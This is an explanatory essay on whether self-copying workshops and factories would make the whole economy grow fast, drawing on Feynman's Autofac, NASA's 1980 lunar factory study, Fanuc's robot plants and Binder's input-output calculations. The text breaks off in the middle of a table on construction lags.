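# Does fast machine self-replication lead to fast economic growth?

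## What is the question, and what does one need to know to follow it?

A self-replicating machine can build a working copy of itself from materials, parts and energy. Engineers have made simple ones since the 1950s, but those needed complicated ready-made parts and did nothing useful. Interest has revived because artificial intelligence (AI) may become able to run machine tools and robot arms as a skilled worker does. A workshop run by such AI could split its time between making ordinary goods and building more workshops. Economists have begun to ask how growth would change if the number of factories and robots no longer depended on the number of people available to run them.

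The estimates appear to conflict. In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, the engineer Carl Feynman (2024) describes a workshop in a one-metre cube that could copy itself in about five weeks. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses official data on American industry to find that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly once a year. Binder also estimates that a $30,000 robot, working around the clock in place of a person who costs $30 an hour, would pay for itself in six weeks. Neither author relies on new inventions beyond the AI itself, so differing optimism about future technology does not explain the gap.

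If a workshop can copy itself in five weeks, why wouldn't the economy double in five weeks too? How much slower would growth be once we account for mines, power lines, planning offices and customers? Answering these questions takes a little arithmetic and growth theory.

### Copying time, doubling time and growth rate

*Copying time* is the time a machine or factory needs to make one more of itself, given its inputs. *Doubling time* is the time a growing quantity takes to double. A quantity that grows at a continuous rate g per year is e^(gt) times as large after t years. Setting this equal to 2 gives a doubling time of 0.693/g years, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Growth of 3% a year therefore means doubling in about 23 years, and a doubling time of five weeks, or 0.096 years, means a growth rate of 7.2, or 720%, per year.

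If the number of workshops doubles every five weeks, one workshop becomes two after five weeks, four after ten and eight after fifteen. After fifty weeks and ten doublings there are 1,024, and by the end of the year there are about 1,350. Feynman rounds this to a thousand after one year and a billion after three.

Two other speeds are useful for comparison. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, call growth "explosive" when world output rises by more than 30% a year, about ten times the normal rate in rich countries. In a 2008 IEEE Spectrum essay, *Economics Of The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson put the doubling time of the world economy at about 15 years.

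| What is growing | Doubling time | Continuous growth rate per year | Size after one year (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feynman's workshops | 5 weeks | 7.2 | about 1,350 |
| Binder's automated economy | about 1 year | 0.69 | 2 |
| "Explosive" growth, at its threshold | 2.6 years | 0.26 | 1.3 |
| World economy, on Hanson's figure | 15 years | 0.046 | 1.05 |

Copying time equals doubling time only if every new workshop starts copying itself at once, the inputs arrive on time, nothing wears out, and no workshop spends time on anything else. If only the last condition fails, and each workshop spends half its hours making parts for customers, a copy takes ten weeks instead of five, and after a year there are about 37 workshops instead of 1,350.

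### Why machines pile up slowly today

Factories already make machines, and some of those machines go into new factories. This loop does not cause runaway growth because factories need workers. Binder points out that building many more factories today would be of little use, because there would be no workers to staff them or use the extra machines and tools they made. So people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Hanson made the same point in a 2008 essay, calling human time and attention "the one permanent shortage in our entire economy".

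Economists express this with a *production function*, a formula that gives output for any quantity of inputs. In a common version,

Y = T × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, equipment), L is labour and T stands for the level of technology. The exponent of one-third matches the share of income that has gone to the owners of capital in developed countries, which Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a guide for readers from outside economics, put at roughly that level over the long run. Double both K and L and output doubles. Double K alone and output rises by only 26%, since each worker now has twice the equipment but the same pair of hands. This is what economists mean by *diminishing returns* to capital. A thousandfold increase in machines, with no more people, would raise output tenfold.

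Diminishing returns also choke off the building of machines. If society reinvests a share s of its output and a share d of its capital wears out each year, then

growth rate of capital = s × (Y/K) − d

As the number of machines grows, each new one adds less output, so Y/K falls. Suppose s is 20%, d is 5%, and a year's output is one-third of the capital stock. Capital then grows at 1.7% a year at first, but this growth slows and stops once the stock is about 54% larger, because all investment then goes into replacing worn-out machines. Rich economies have kept growing because technology has made each worker more productive, by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

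How much the shortage of workers limits output depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input or good can replace another. If the price of one input falls by 1% relative to another, and buyers respond by using ε% more of it relative to the other, the elasticity is ε. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero because extra left shoes don't make any more pairs, so people buy equal numbers of each however cheap left shoes become. For two brands of identical salt, the elasticity would be close to infinite. The dividing line is an elasticity of one, below which the scarce input limits total output.

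The production function above has an elasticity of one, which may overstate how much machines add to output. Trammell and Korinek's guide cites substantially lower estimates for labour and capital. If the elasticity were one-half and income were initially split equally between capital and labour, a thousandfold increase in machines would not quite double output, and no further increase would push it past double.

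### When machines replace the workers

Now suppose that a machine can do everything a worker can. In a later paper with the same title, Trammell and Korinek (2023) take the extreme case, in which machines and people are perfect substitutes. Output is then whatever the machines produce plus whatever the people produce. As the machines multiply, the human part becomes too small to matter, and what remains is

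Y = AK

Economists call this the *AK model*. The letter A has a concrete meaning here: it is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Put Y = AK into the equation for the growth of capital and K cancels out:

growth rate = sA − d

The growth rate equals reinvested output per machine minus the depreciation rate, and it no longer falls as the stock of machines grows. If a machine can build one machine a year, the economy reinvests 80% of output, and 10% of machines wear out each year, the growth rate is 0.7 per year and the stock doubles in about one year. If reinvestment falls to 20%, the growth rate drops to 0.1 and doubling takes about seven years. Growth is fastest when all output is reinvested. For given production methods, this maximum rate is named after the mathematician John von Neumann, and Binder's series *The AI industrial explosion* (2026) aims to calculate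 it for the United States.

Feynman's workshop takes five weeks to double, so it can make 10.4 copies a year. With full reinvestment and no wear, the formula gives a growth rate of 10.4 a year, which means doubling every three and a half weeks instead of five. The formula's doubling time is too short because the AK model treats each fraction of a machine as productive as soon as it exists, whereas a half-built workshop produces nothing. The delay between committing resources to new capital and that capital starting to produce is called the *lag*, and it is much longer than five weeks for a power station or a chip factory.

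The AK model can hold even when each input has diminishing returns on its own. A thousand lathes with no furnaces would still be mostly useless, but investment can now enlarge every input together. Erdil and Besiroglu show this with an ordinary production function, with an exponent of 0.7 on labour and 0.3 on capital, in which "labour" includes AI workers that money can buy. Since the exponents add up to one, doubling both labour and capital doubles output, and growth can continue without any new technology. If an AI system that does one worker's job costs $15,000, they find that reinvesting about 20% of output is enough for growth of 30% a year. That cost covers computing and electricity but not a robot body, so it suits office work better than foundry work.

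Samuel Hammond, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), objects that the AK model is a knife-edge case. If the exponent on capital is even slightly below one, diminishing returns come back and growth eventually fades. This is mathematically correct, but the fading can take a long time. With an exponent of 0.95, a thousandfold increase in machines lowers output per machine by 29%, which would slow an economy that doubles every year but come nowhere near stopping it. With an exponent of two-thirds, the same increase lowers output per machine by 90%. The objection is therefore stronger the more production depends on inputs that investment cannot increase.

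### Full automation, physical output and GDP

The AK model requires *full automation*, a state in which machines can do every task needed to produce goods and more machines. This doesn't have to include every human job. Binder notes that whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters makes no difference to how fast factories can build factories. But if production is only partially automated, one remaining human job can matter a great deal. If a human inspector must approve every new furnace and there are only ten inspectors, a hundredfold increase in furnace-making machinery will mostly add furnaces that are waiting for approval.

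A slow task of this sort, which limits output because faster tasks cannot replace it, is a *weak link*. The elasticity of substitution between such tasks is low, as it is between left and right shoes. The economists Jones and Tonetti have estimated how much this mattered in American private business. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, while the machines doing those tasks improved as they actually did, about 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 (the growth in output that increases in capital and labour do not explain) would have disappeared. Most of the gain therefore came from using machines for new tasks rather than from improving them at tasks already automated.

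Binder's one-year doubling time is for *physical output*, the quantity of goods produced, such as tonnes of steel, kilowatt-hours of electricity and numbers of machines. These quantities have different units, so combining them into a total requires giving each a weight. If every quantity doubles together, the total doubles too, whatever the weights.

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American figures, defines *gross domestic product* (GDP) in its *Glossary* (2016) as the market value of the goods, services and structures an economy produces in a period, less the value of whatever it used up in producing them. Real GDP removes the effect of changing prices. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, explains the principle with consumer goods. Real growth is an average of the growth rates of all goods, weighted by each good's share of spending.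 If factory goods take 20% of spending, a 10% increase in their quantity adds 2% to the total. If they later become so cheap that they take only 5%, the same increase adds 0.5%. Statisticians do update the shares; BEA, for example, calculates each annual change with weights from two adjacent years.

A large increase in cheap machinery could therefore show up as a much smaller increase in GDP. Trammell thinks self-copying robots could bring an explosion in prosperity without an explosion in GDP, and that the reverse is equally possible. Binder does not try to convert physical output into GDP, reasoning that an industrial explosion (accelerating physical growth in which automated factories build more automated factories) would disrupt the prices needed for the conversion.

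### What could hold growth back

Proponents of fast growth also discuss what could slow it. Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine counterarguments, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, bottlenecks in production and a preference for goods made by people. Binder considers natural resources, the choice of where to build, regulation and the tasks that machines cannot do. These obstacles fall into four groups: limited inputs, the choice of where to build, regulation, and the need or preference for human work.

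Inputs are the ores, fuels, electricity, chips and equipment that new machines require. If they become harder to get, each machine takes more effort to make, and A falls. Places matter because a factory needs a site with power, water and transport, and because materials have to travel between sites. Permissions matter because zoning, building permits and bans can lengthen the lag or stop investors from turning savings into machines, though investors may build in another jurisdiction instead. People matter wherever a task still needs a human or a customer insists on one, because every such task puts L back into the production function.

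## How quickly could a workshop or factory copy itself?

Feynman's estimate of five weeks, in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, starts with how long one machinist with an ordinary machine shop and enough steel would need to make a copy of every machine in the shop. Feynman took the price of the machines, subtracted the cost of the steel, and treated the rest as pay for the people who made them. This came to about a year's work. A professional machinist agreed, which Feynman counts as weak evidence that the figure isn't wildly off.

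The estimate could be too high because the price of a lathe also covers transport, marketing and profit, which Feynman counts as labour. It could also be too low because lathe makers work in specialised factories, and a lone machinist without their equipment might need many more hours. Feynman tries to allow for this by including small machines for winding motors, drawing wire, rolling sheet metal and grinding ball bearings, but admits that the estimate is too low if another important machine is missing.

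The proposed workshop, which Feynman calls an Autofac, is a one-metre metal shed weighing about 50 kg. It holds these machines, a computer-controlled mill and lathe, an oven, a press, hand tools and a two-armed robot 30 cm tall. Three adjustments turn the machinist's year into the Autofac's copying time:

1 year × 1/5 (small size) × 1/4 (no rest) × 2 (clumsiness) = 0.1 year, or about five weeks

The factor of one-fifth comes from a scaling law. The machines are a fifth of the usual size in each dimension, but their moving parts travel at the usual speed, so a cutting tool that crosses a one-metre part in ten seconds crosses a 20-centimetre part in two. Removing metal also takes a fifth of the time, because the small part has 1/125 of the volume and a proportionally smaller cut has 1/25 of the cross-section. Stiffness and accuracy stay the same relative to the size of the part.

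Some equipment doesn't follow this law. As a machine shrinks, its electric motors have to take up a larger share of it. Small ovens have more surface area for their volume, so they lose heat faster. Feynman thinks both problems are tolerable at one-fifth scale, but he doesn't want to go smaller because the Autofac would then need watchmakers' techniques.

The other two factors are rougher estimates. A machinist works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so a robot working without a break would work about four times as many hours. Binder points out in *The AI industrial explosion* that even autonomous factories would need some downtime, because equipment has to cool and cutting tools wear out. The factor of two for clumsiness is a guess. If the robot worked at a quarter of a machinist's speed instead of half, a copy would take ten weeks.

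Wear matters much less, because most machines in a fast-growing population are new. Feynman expects each Autofac to make at least seven copies before it wears out. If every machine stopped working after exactly seven copies, there would be 1,004 working machines after fifty weeks, compared with 1,024 if none wore out.

### What has to come from outside

To copy itself, the Autofac turns a 60 kg package of materials into a new Autofac and a can of scrap and used lubricant. Feynman estimates that the materials are 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else by weight. The machine also draws 3 kW of electricity continuously, or about 2,500 kWh per copy, and needs a link to the data centre that runs most of its software.

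Feynman calls this 2% the "starter pack". It weighs about a kilogram and contains the electronics, copper wire, insulation, grinding wheels, abrasive powder, heat-resistant clay, welding tips and paint. Lubricant, which Feynman hopes the machines might one day make from carbon dioxide, adds another three or four kilograms.

At first the steel and electricity come from outside too. Later, groups of Autofacs would build wind turbines and steel mills, though Feynman hasn't worked out what tools and materials the turbines need. A steel mill can't be very small, because a small mass of molten steel cools too quickly. Feynman guesses that the smallest sensible batch is a cubic metre, enough for 100 Autofacs, and that a mill making five batches a day could supply 15,000 machines. So the smallest system that makes its own steel is much larger than a one-metre shed.

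The starter packs would still have to come from elsewhere. Feynman imagines a billion Autofacs on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic after three years, which would require a billion packs. The table shows how quickly the makers of the packs would have to expand.

| Time since the first Autofac | Number of Autofacs | Packs used in the latest five weeks | Packs per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 weeks | 1,024 | 512 | 15 |
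| 100 weeks | 1.05 million | 524,000 | 15,000 |
| 150 weeks | 1.07 billion | 537 million | 15 million |

The pack makers' output has to double every five weeks as well. Suppose they can never deliver more than ten million packs a year. The Autofacs would reach this limit after about 100 weeks, when there were a million of them. Their number would then grow by ten million a year, and reaching a billion would take another century. Each machine could still copy itself in five weeks, but most would be idle for lack of packs.

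If the pack makers' output doubled every two years, the number of Autofacs would eventually double every two years too. Feynman's answer is to make the packs cheaper as their makers gain experience, but somebody would still have to add chip factories and wire mills as fast as the number of Autofacs grew. To multiply faster than pack output, the Autofacs would have to make more of the pack themselves or need less of it per machine.

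### What readers objected to

Several readers of the essay thought the list of inputs was too short. One pointed out that replacing worn drill bits and milling cutters is a major cost for machine shops, and that modern ones are usually made of carbide, which the Autofac can't produce. Feynman replied that the Autofac could use an older method of cutting tools from soft steel, hardening them with heat, and softening them again for sharpening when they wear down. Another reader answered that the steel for such tools contains uncommon metals, and that industry pays for carbide because it is worth the money.

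A similar exchange concerned alloys. An oven's heating elements need an alloy such as nichrome, and motors need stacks of thin plates made from electrical steel. Factories stamp out these plates in huge numbers, and milling them one by one would take far too long. Feynman agreed that milling would be too slow, pointed to the Autofac's sheet-rolling machine, and guessed that about six alloys would be enough.

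Feynman accepts that the Autofac would be less efficient than specialised industry, but argues that fast copying matters more than efficiency as long as the Autofac's products are worth more than its inputs. A full-size machine shop run by the same robot would need 25 weeks to copy itself. After two years the full-size shops would weigh 100 tonnes and the Autofacs 50,000 tonnes, even though a single shop weighs 125 times as much as an Autofac. This is a good argument for small machines, but it doesn't justify every simplification, because slower cutting tools and more handwork would lengthen the copying time.

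Another reader wondered whether each generation would be less precise than the last. Feynman replied convincingly that between 1750 and 1840 toolmakers developed methods for making more precise tools from less precise ones, and that the Autofac could use these methods in every generation.

Chips are harder to make. One reader suggested that 1980s chips would be good enough, but added that even these require a couple of dozen exotic, extremely pure materials. The Autofacs would have to build a chemical industry before they could make any chips. Feynman avoids the problem by importing all the electronics. Another reader objected that weight is a misleading measure of how much the Autofac makes for itself, since most of the effort goes into the starter pack. Feynman conceded that the starter pack's contents are far more valuable per kilogram than steel. An Autofac that made everything except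 the pack would be 98% self-made by weight, but much less by value.

The most detailed objection came from a reader whose former employer had spent more than a decade trying to fully automate its machining. Its machines often ran for six hours or more without help. But once or twice a shift, somebody had to use a screwdriver to replace the cutting edges, then spend 30 to 60 minutes getting the parts back to the right size. Tangled metal shavings had to be cleared, sometimes every 15 minutes. Dirt on a part caused a bad measurement, which led to a bad adjustment and one or two scrapped parts. Two robots broke down because their badly routed wires had flexed too often. Even so, the automated lines were more productive than manual ones, and the company made a lot of money.

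Feynman thinks that a mobile pair of robot arms could do these jobs, and that engineers could fix each software fault once for all the machines. Resetting the machines alone would still take between 6% and 25% of an eight-hour shift if the robot were as slow as the human operators. Feynman also needs the rate at which each machine calls for human help to fall faster than the number of machines rises, and calls this "a hope and only a hope".

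### NASA's lunar factory

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, describes a 100-tonne "seed" factory that would land on the Moon, dig up soil, extract metals and other materials, make parts and use them to expand itself. Solar cells would provide the power.

Self-replicating machinery was attractive because it would save time. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes how an earlier NASA working group compared two ways of making a million tonnes of solar cells, starting with 100 tonnes of equipment on the Moon. The group estimated that ordinary machinery would take 6,000 years, while machinery that copied itself would take less than 20.

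The team chose the lunar factory's copying time of one year as a starting point, though people sometimes cite it as a finding. Freitas and Zachary (1981), in a conference paper on the design, call it a "trial replication time". The mathematician Edward Moore had used the same round number in 1956 for "artificial living plants", machines that would feed on air, seawater and sand. According to Freitas and Merkle, Moore calculated that one plant would become more than a billion in 30 years if copying took a year, but he did not show that copying would take a year.

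The NASA team checked whether a year was plausible by estimating the weight of the equipment needed to process and assemble 100 tonnes a year. The total was 63 to 146 tonnes, which is consistent with a 100-tonne seed. Their estimates of its power needs ranged from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, a 24-fold spread, and Freitas and Gilbreath call the numbers crude. The team's growth table also allows two calendar years for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory on the Moon would be in the dark half the time.

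If each factory built copies on its own, there would be 512 factories after ten working years, with the first year spent setting up the seed. The team noticed that the number would grow faster if all the existing factories worked together on each new one. The first copy would take a year, the second six months, the third four months and so on. The number would then grow about 2.7-fold each year instead of doubling, and reach 12,367 after the same ten years. The AK model gives the same growth rate for a copying time of one year.

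#### How much can a factory make for itself?

The study's more lasting contribution is its analysis of *closure*, the share of its own parts and materials that a machine can make for itself. To copy itself completely, a factory needs closure in matter, energy and information, meaning it must be able to make all its parts, power itself and control the work. The early Autofac does not fully achieve any of the three, because it depends on outside materials, electricity and computing.

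For parts, the team asked whether the factory can make every kind, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. How fast it can make them determines the copying time. If a workshop's only grinder takes ten weeks to make a set of bearings, a copy takes ten weeks, even if every other machine finishes in five.

Adding a machine to make a missing part can create a need for other missing parts. A factory that can't make ball bearings, for example, needs a bearing machine, which may contain parts that the factory can't make either. The full list of missing parts is finite only if each added part requires, on average, fewer than one further new part. With an average of 0.5, the full list is twice as long as the original, and with 0.9 it is ten times as long. The world economy makes all its own machines, so a finite list must exist, but Freitas and Gilbreath say that the minimum size of a self-sufficient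 machine economy is unknown.

Earlier studies of space manufacturing had found that factories could make 90% to 96% of what they needed by weight. The remainder, which engineers called "vitamin parts", included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. To see what it would cost to do without such imports, the NASA team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of new factory. For a single element this is

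R = O / (E × I)

where O is the element's share of the factory's weight, I is its share of the soil and E is the fraction that the factory manages to extract, which the team set at 93%. Lunar soil is 13.2% iron, so a factory that is half iron needs about 4 kg of soil per kilogram for its iron. But the soil contains only 14.4 parts per million of copper. If the factory is just 1% copper, it needs about 750 kg of soil per kilogram. The same soil can supply several elements, so the scarcest one relative to need sets the total.

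The team compared three recipes for the factory, two based on the materials that American industry uses and one based on the team's own design.

| Recipe | Number of elements | Soil per tonne of factory, with no imported materials | Soil for a 100-tonne copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| American industry, full list | 84 | 2,984 tonnes | 298,400 tonnes |
| American industry, shorter list | 28 | 1,631 tonnes | 163,100 tonnes |
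| NASA's lunar design | 18 | 45 tonnes | 4,500 tonnes |

All three recipes reach 90% closure with only 2 to 14 tonnes of soil per tonne of factory. The last few per cent can require hundreds of times more digging. The factory would then need more excavators, chemical plant and power, and would have to copy those too. The team concluded that importing 5% to 10% might be cheaper than making everything. Using fewer and more common materials also helps a great deal, which supports Feynman's preference for steel.

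But imports bring back the problem of the starter packs. If 5% of its mass is imported, each lunar factory needs five tonnes from Earth. Growing from 256 factories to 512 in the tenth working year would take 1,280 tonnes of deliveries, nearly thirteen times the weight of the original seed. NASA never tested any of this on the Moon or Earth. The agency's leadership changed in 1981, and the new administration didn't fund the project.

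### Factories that make machines today

In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Robin Hanson writes that ordinary factories already double physical capital in "a few weeks to a few months", and that the economy grows more slowly because the number of workers can't keep up. If machines could replace almost all of those workers, Hanson thinks the economy could double every month or so. A monthly doubling would also fit Hanson's reading of history, in which the doubling time fell from 250,000 years among foragers to 1,000 years among farmers and 15 years in the industrial era.

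Hanson gives no data on factories, and the answer depends on how we count the parts they buy. Suppose a factory has $10 million of equipment and sells $60 million of machines a year. Every two months, it produces machines worth as much as its own equipment. But if it spends $45 million a year on parts and materials, it adds only $15 million of value, and needs eight months to add as much as its equipment is worth. A second factory would need its own supply of parts, so the suppliers' equipment has to expand as well.

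In 1981 the Japanese company Fanuc opened a plant that made robots. According to Freitas and Merkle, the plant cost $38 million, and Fanuc expected it to produce about $70 million of robots and other equipment in its first year. At that rate it would produce goods worth its own cost every six and a half months. This is slower than Hanson's range suggests for most factories, and the time would be longer if the cost of parts were subtracted from the value of the output.

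Fanuc's plant ran for one or two of its three daily shifts with nobody present, though it still had about 100 supervisory staff. Industrial robots did most of the work of making other robots. The company planned to expand to $300 million of output with 200 people, less than a tenth of the usual workforce, but the plant proved uneconomical and eventually closed. Fanuc tried again in 1998 with a factory in which a two-armed robot, guided by cameras and force sensors, assembled smaller robots. Freitas and Merkle call these robots self-replicating "given parts". That condition matters because assembling a robot from finished motors, gears and circuit boards leaves out most of the work of making one.

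Other factories had automated different pieces of the process by the early 2000s. IBM made keyboards in Texas without anyone touching them during production, though technicians looked after the machines and drivers brought the materials. SciNet designed a $3.2 million plant that would make more than 700 kinds of small factory housed in shipping containers, including ones for machine tools, ball bearings and generators. Freitas and Merkle found no information on whether the small factories could together build another such plant, and people would still have to operate them.

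In 2004, products with both mechanical and electrical parts were still assembled largely by hand. Fitting bundles of wires was particularly hard to automate, and robots contain many wires. Engineers also had to design and debug almost every automated assembly line for its specific product. A self-copying factory would need this work done for hundreds of different parts, or software that could do it.

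RepRap, a project to build a 3D printer that can print its own parts, started instead with a small, cheap machine. The printer makes only the parts unique to its design, and someone has to buy the standard components and add them by hand, as the blog post *Machine replicates itself* explains. RepRap's developers announced success when one printer had made those unique parts for a second. Later research has tried to reduce the number of components that must be bought. *Are self replicating machines feasible* describes early work on printing motors and electronics from materials found on the Moon, and concludes that self-replicating machines are "within reach".

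The main reason to expect more than Fanuc achieved in 1981 is that better AI could take over much of the supervision, fault-finding and line design that people still do. In *The Industrial Explosion* (May 2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, still described physical work as a mixture of human labour and specialised robots. It expects AI to direct human workers first, with fully autonomous robot factories coming later. People disagree about how much later. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluator METR argues that AI systems able to maintain and expand themselves without people are nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks they may never arrive. Their disagreement is partly about how well today's humanoid robots work and partly about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that workers have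 but nobody has written down.

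## Why would a whole economy copy itself more slowly than the machines in it?

A workshop can copy itself at full speed only if the steel mills, chip plants and power stations that supply it expand just as fast. Those suppliers have their own suppliers, and many of them buy machines from workshops. In *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, von Neumann (1945) worked out how fast industries that supply one another can grow together.

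The model consists of goods and production processes. In one period, each process uses up fixed amounts of some goods and makes fixed amounts of others. Doubling the scale of a process doubles its inputs and outputs. Von Neumann treated a worn lathe as a different good from a new one, so a process can start with steel and a new lathe and end with gears and a slightly worn lathe. A job that takes longer than one period becomes several processes, with half-finished goods passing from one to the next.

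How fast an economy can grow depends on the scale at which it runs each process. For any choice of scales, the good with the lowest ratio of output to use limits growth. If steel output is 1.5 times steel use but electricity output is only 1.2 times electricity use, the economy can be at most 1.2 times as large in the next period. Moving resources from steel to electricity raises the lower ratio, and growth is fastest when no further move can raise it. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) explains that all goods then have the same growth factor, and that the paths that make an economy largest in the long run stay close to this balanced mix.

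Von Neumann assumed that natural resources and labour could expand without limit, that workers consumed only the necessities of life, and that everything else went back into production. The assumption about labour was unrealistic in 1945, but it is much more reasonable under full automation.

### An economy with two industries

Imagine an economy with one kind of machine, which can work either as a tool in a workshop or as a generator in a power station.

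- In a workshop, a machine makes ten new machines a year.
- Each new machine takes one unit of electricity to make.
- In a power station, a machine generates 1.25 units of electricity a year.

If electricity were free, the workshop machines would grow at a rate of 10 per year and double in 25 days. But each generator needs 0.8 years to produce the electricity used to make it, so even if workshops were free, the generators could grow at only 1.25 per year and would take almost seven months to double.

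Now put the two together. One workshop machine makes ten machines a year, which takes ten units of electricity, which takes eight generators. So nine machines make ten machines a year:

growth rate = 10 / (1 + 8) = 1.11 per year

The economy doubles in seven and a half months. To keep the balance, eight of every nine new machines have to become generators.

A quicker way to get this answer is to add up the payback times and divide 1 by the total. The *payback time* of a piece of capital is the time it takes to produce enough output to replace itself. It is 0.1 years for the workshop machines and 0.8 years for the generators, so the total is 0.9 years and the answer is 1/0.9, or about 1.11 per year.

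Making the workshop machines ten times faster raises the growth rate only from 1.11 to 1.23, because the economy still needs eight generators for every ten machines it makes in a year. Doubling each generator's output instead would raise it to 2.0. Wear subtracts directly from the growth rate, which falls from 1.11 to 1.01 if a tenth of all machines break down each year.

### From two industries to 398

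An *input-output table* is an official table of what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. According to Binder, the projection was right to within a couple of percentage points. This suggests that the inputs each industry needs per unit of output are fairly stable over five years of ordinary growth, although an economy that doubled every year would be a much harder test of that stability.

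*The AI industrial explosion* calculates the von Neumann growth rate from American tables covering 398 industries. The main table shows how many dollars of steel, electricity and every other good go into a dollar's worth of each product, such as cars. Companion tables give the buildings and equipment each industry holds, divided into about 60 types such as trucks, warehouses and metalworking machinery. Binder adds the public roads, water systems and power utilities that private industry depends on, which raises the total capital from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. Equipment typically loses 10% to 20% of its value a year, and structures lose 2% to 4%.

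These figures go into one equation for each good, which together read

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists every industry's output. Ax is what industries use up making that output, Dx replaces worn-out capital, and gBx is the new capital they need to grow at rate g. B holds the capital required per dollar of annual output, so an industry that needs four dollars of buildings and machines for each dollar of yearly sales slows growth more than one that needs fifty cents. The von Neumann growth rate is the highest g at which no good runs short, with nothing left over for households or exports.

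If labour were free and factories kept their current hours, the economy would grow at a rate of 0.61 per year, doubling in 1.1 years. Binder then adds the cost of robots and computing, more expensive raw materials and energy, and the time it takes to build things.

| What the calculation includes | Current plant use | Round-the-clock shifts, with downtime | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
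| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Adding robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Adding dearer resources | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Adding lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Doubling time with all of these | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | 9 months |

The middle column is the most useful, since robots can work all night but furnaces still need maintenance. Its final figure is 0.59 per year. Binder assumes that machines wear out at the same annual rate however much they are used. If wear rose in proportion to output instead, the free-labour rate in this column would be only about 0.025 lower.

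Robots and computing make little difference to how fast the whole economy copies itself. In the fastest-growing version of the economy, robot-making accounts for 1.4% of output and data centres for 0.5%, while construction accounts for 19.5%. Binder's six-week payback time for a robot comes from comparing its price with wages, and excludes the factory it works in.

Binder's essay goes too far in concluding that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would have no significant effect. With round-the-clock shifts, the series' own figures show that such an increase cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from less than 11 months to 18. A tenfold error is not far-fetched, because the computing cost depends on an estimate of how much computing matches a human brain, and the plausible range for that estimate spans a factor of 10,000.

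The American result is typical of rich countries. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using coarser tables with 45 industries. Leaving out Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data gave implausibly high results, the maximum growth rates run from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54. The United States also comes out at 0.54 on this method, compared with 0.61 from the detailed tables. At these rates, the German economy would double in 1.8 years and the French economy in about a year. The countries use similar machinery and accounting rules, so comparing them can't reveal an error that all the tables share. Binder found no reliable data for China.

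### Fast machine shops in a slower economy

Binder has also calculated payback times for individual American industries. For this version, Binder assumed that robots work round the clock, left out construction delays, and excluded offices and other capital that only human workers need.

| Industry | Payback time | Highest growth rate this would allow (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 10 days | 35.8 |
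| Iron and steel | 18 days | 20.1 |
| Machine shops | 19 days | 19.1 |
| Machine-tool makers | 29 days | 12.6 |
| Electricity | 30 days | 12.3 |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 9.0 |
| Whole economy | about 10 months | 1.15 |

A machine shop pays for itself in 19 days, faster than Feynman's five-week workshop. Yet the whole economy can't grow faster than 1.15 per year, so it needs at least seven months to double, which is slower than every industry in the table.

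The 19 days cover only the machine-shop work that goes into a new machine shop, including work that arrives through suppliers, such as making parts for the truck that delivers the steel. The figure also holds only if the steel mill and the trucking firm have spare capacity. When the whole economy is doubling, spare capacity soon runs out, so each new machine shop also requires a bit more steel mill, power station and road. Payback times don't add up exactly across several hundred industries, as they did in the two-industry example, but many short ones can still add up to ten months.

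So today's economy has no single sector with a much longer payback time than the rest, like the power station in the example. Electricity would become such a sector if solar panels replaced fossil fuels, because its payback time would rise to about 1.6 years.

The table also shows a gap in Hanson's argument for a monthly doubling. Many factories may well produce equipment worth as much as they are within weeks, but the economy could still take longer to double, as it did in the example with the 25-day workshop.

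For the same reason, shrinking only the workshop to a fifth of its size would do little for the economy. Feynman's reply is to shrink everything else too, let the tiny economy multiply, and use a small part of it to build full-size goods. This would work for machinery that speeds up as it shrinks, but the ovens, electric motors and steel mills that scale down poorly would take up a growing share of the capital.

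### The cost of waiting

The equation for the 398 industries, like the AK model, leaves out lags. To see what they do to growth, take an economy with one kind of capital, K. Each unit makes *a* new units a year, all of them for reinvestment, and new capital starts work after a lag of T years. The capital that starts work today therefore came from the smaller stock that existed T years ago:

growth of K per year = a × K(T years ago)

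If capital grows at a steady rate g, the stock T years ago was smaller than today's by a factor of e^(gT). Substituting this and cancelling K gives

g × e^(gT) = a

Without a lag, g equals *a*. With a lag, fast growth partly limits itself, because the faster the economy grows, the smaller the earlier stock is compared with today's.

Feynman's workshop, where *a* is 10.4 per year, is a good test of the formula. Materials go into each copy gradually over five weeks, so the average lag is two and a half weeks. With that lag, the formula gives a growth rate of 7.3 per year and a doubling time of 4.9 weeks, almost exactly the correct five weeks. The AK model, which has no lag, gave three and a half weeks.

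The table shows growth rates per year for slower and faster machines.

| Lag | a = 1 | a = 10 | a = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 10 | 100 |
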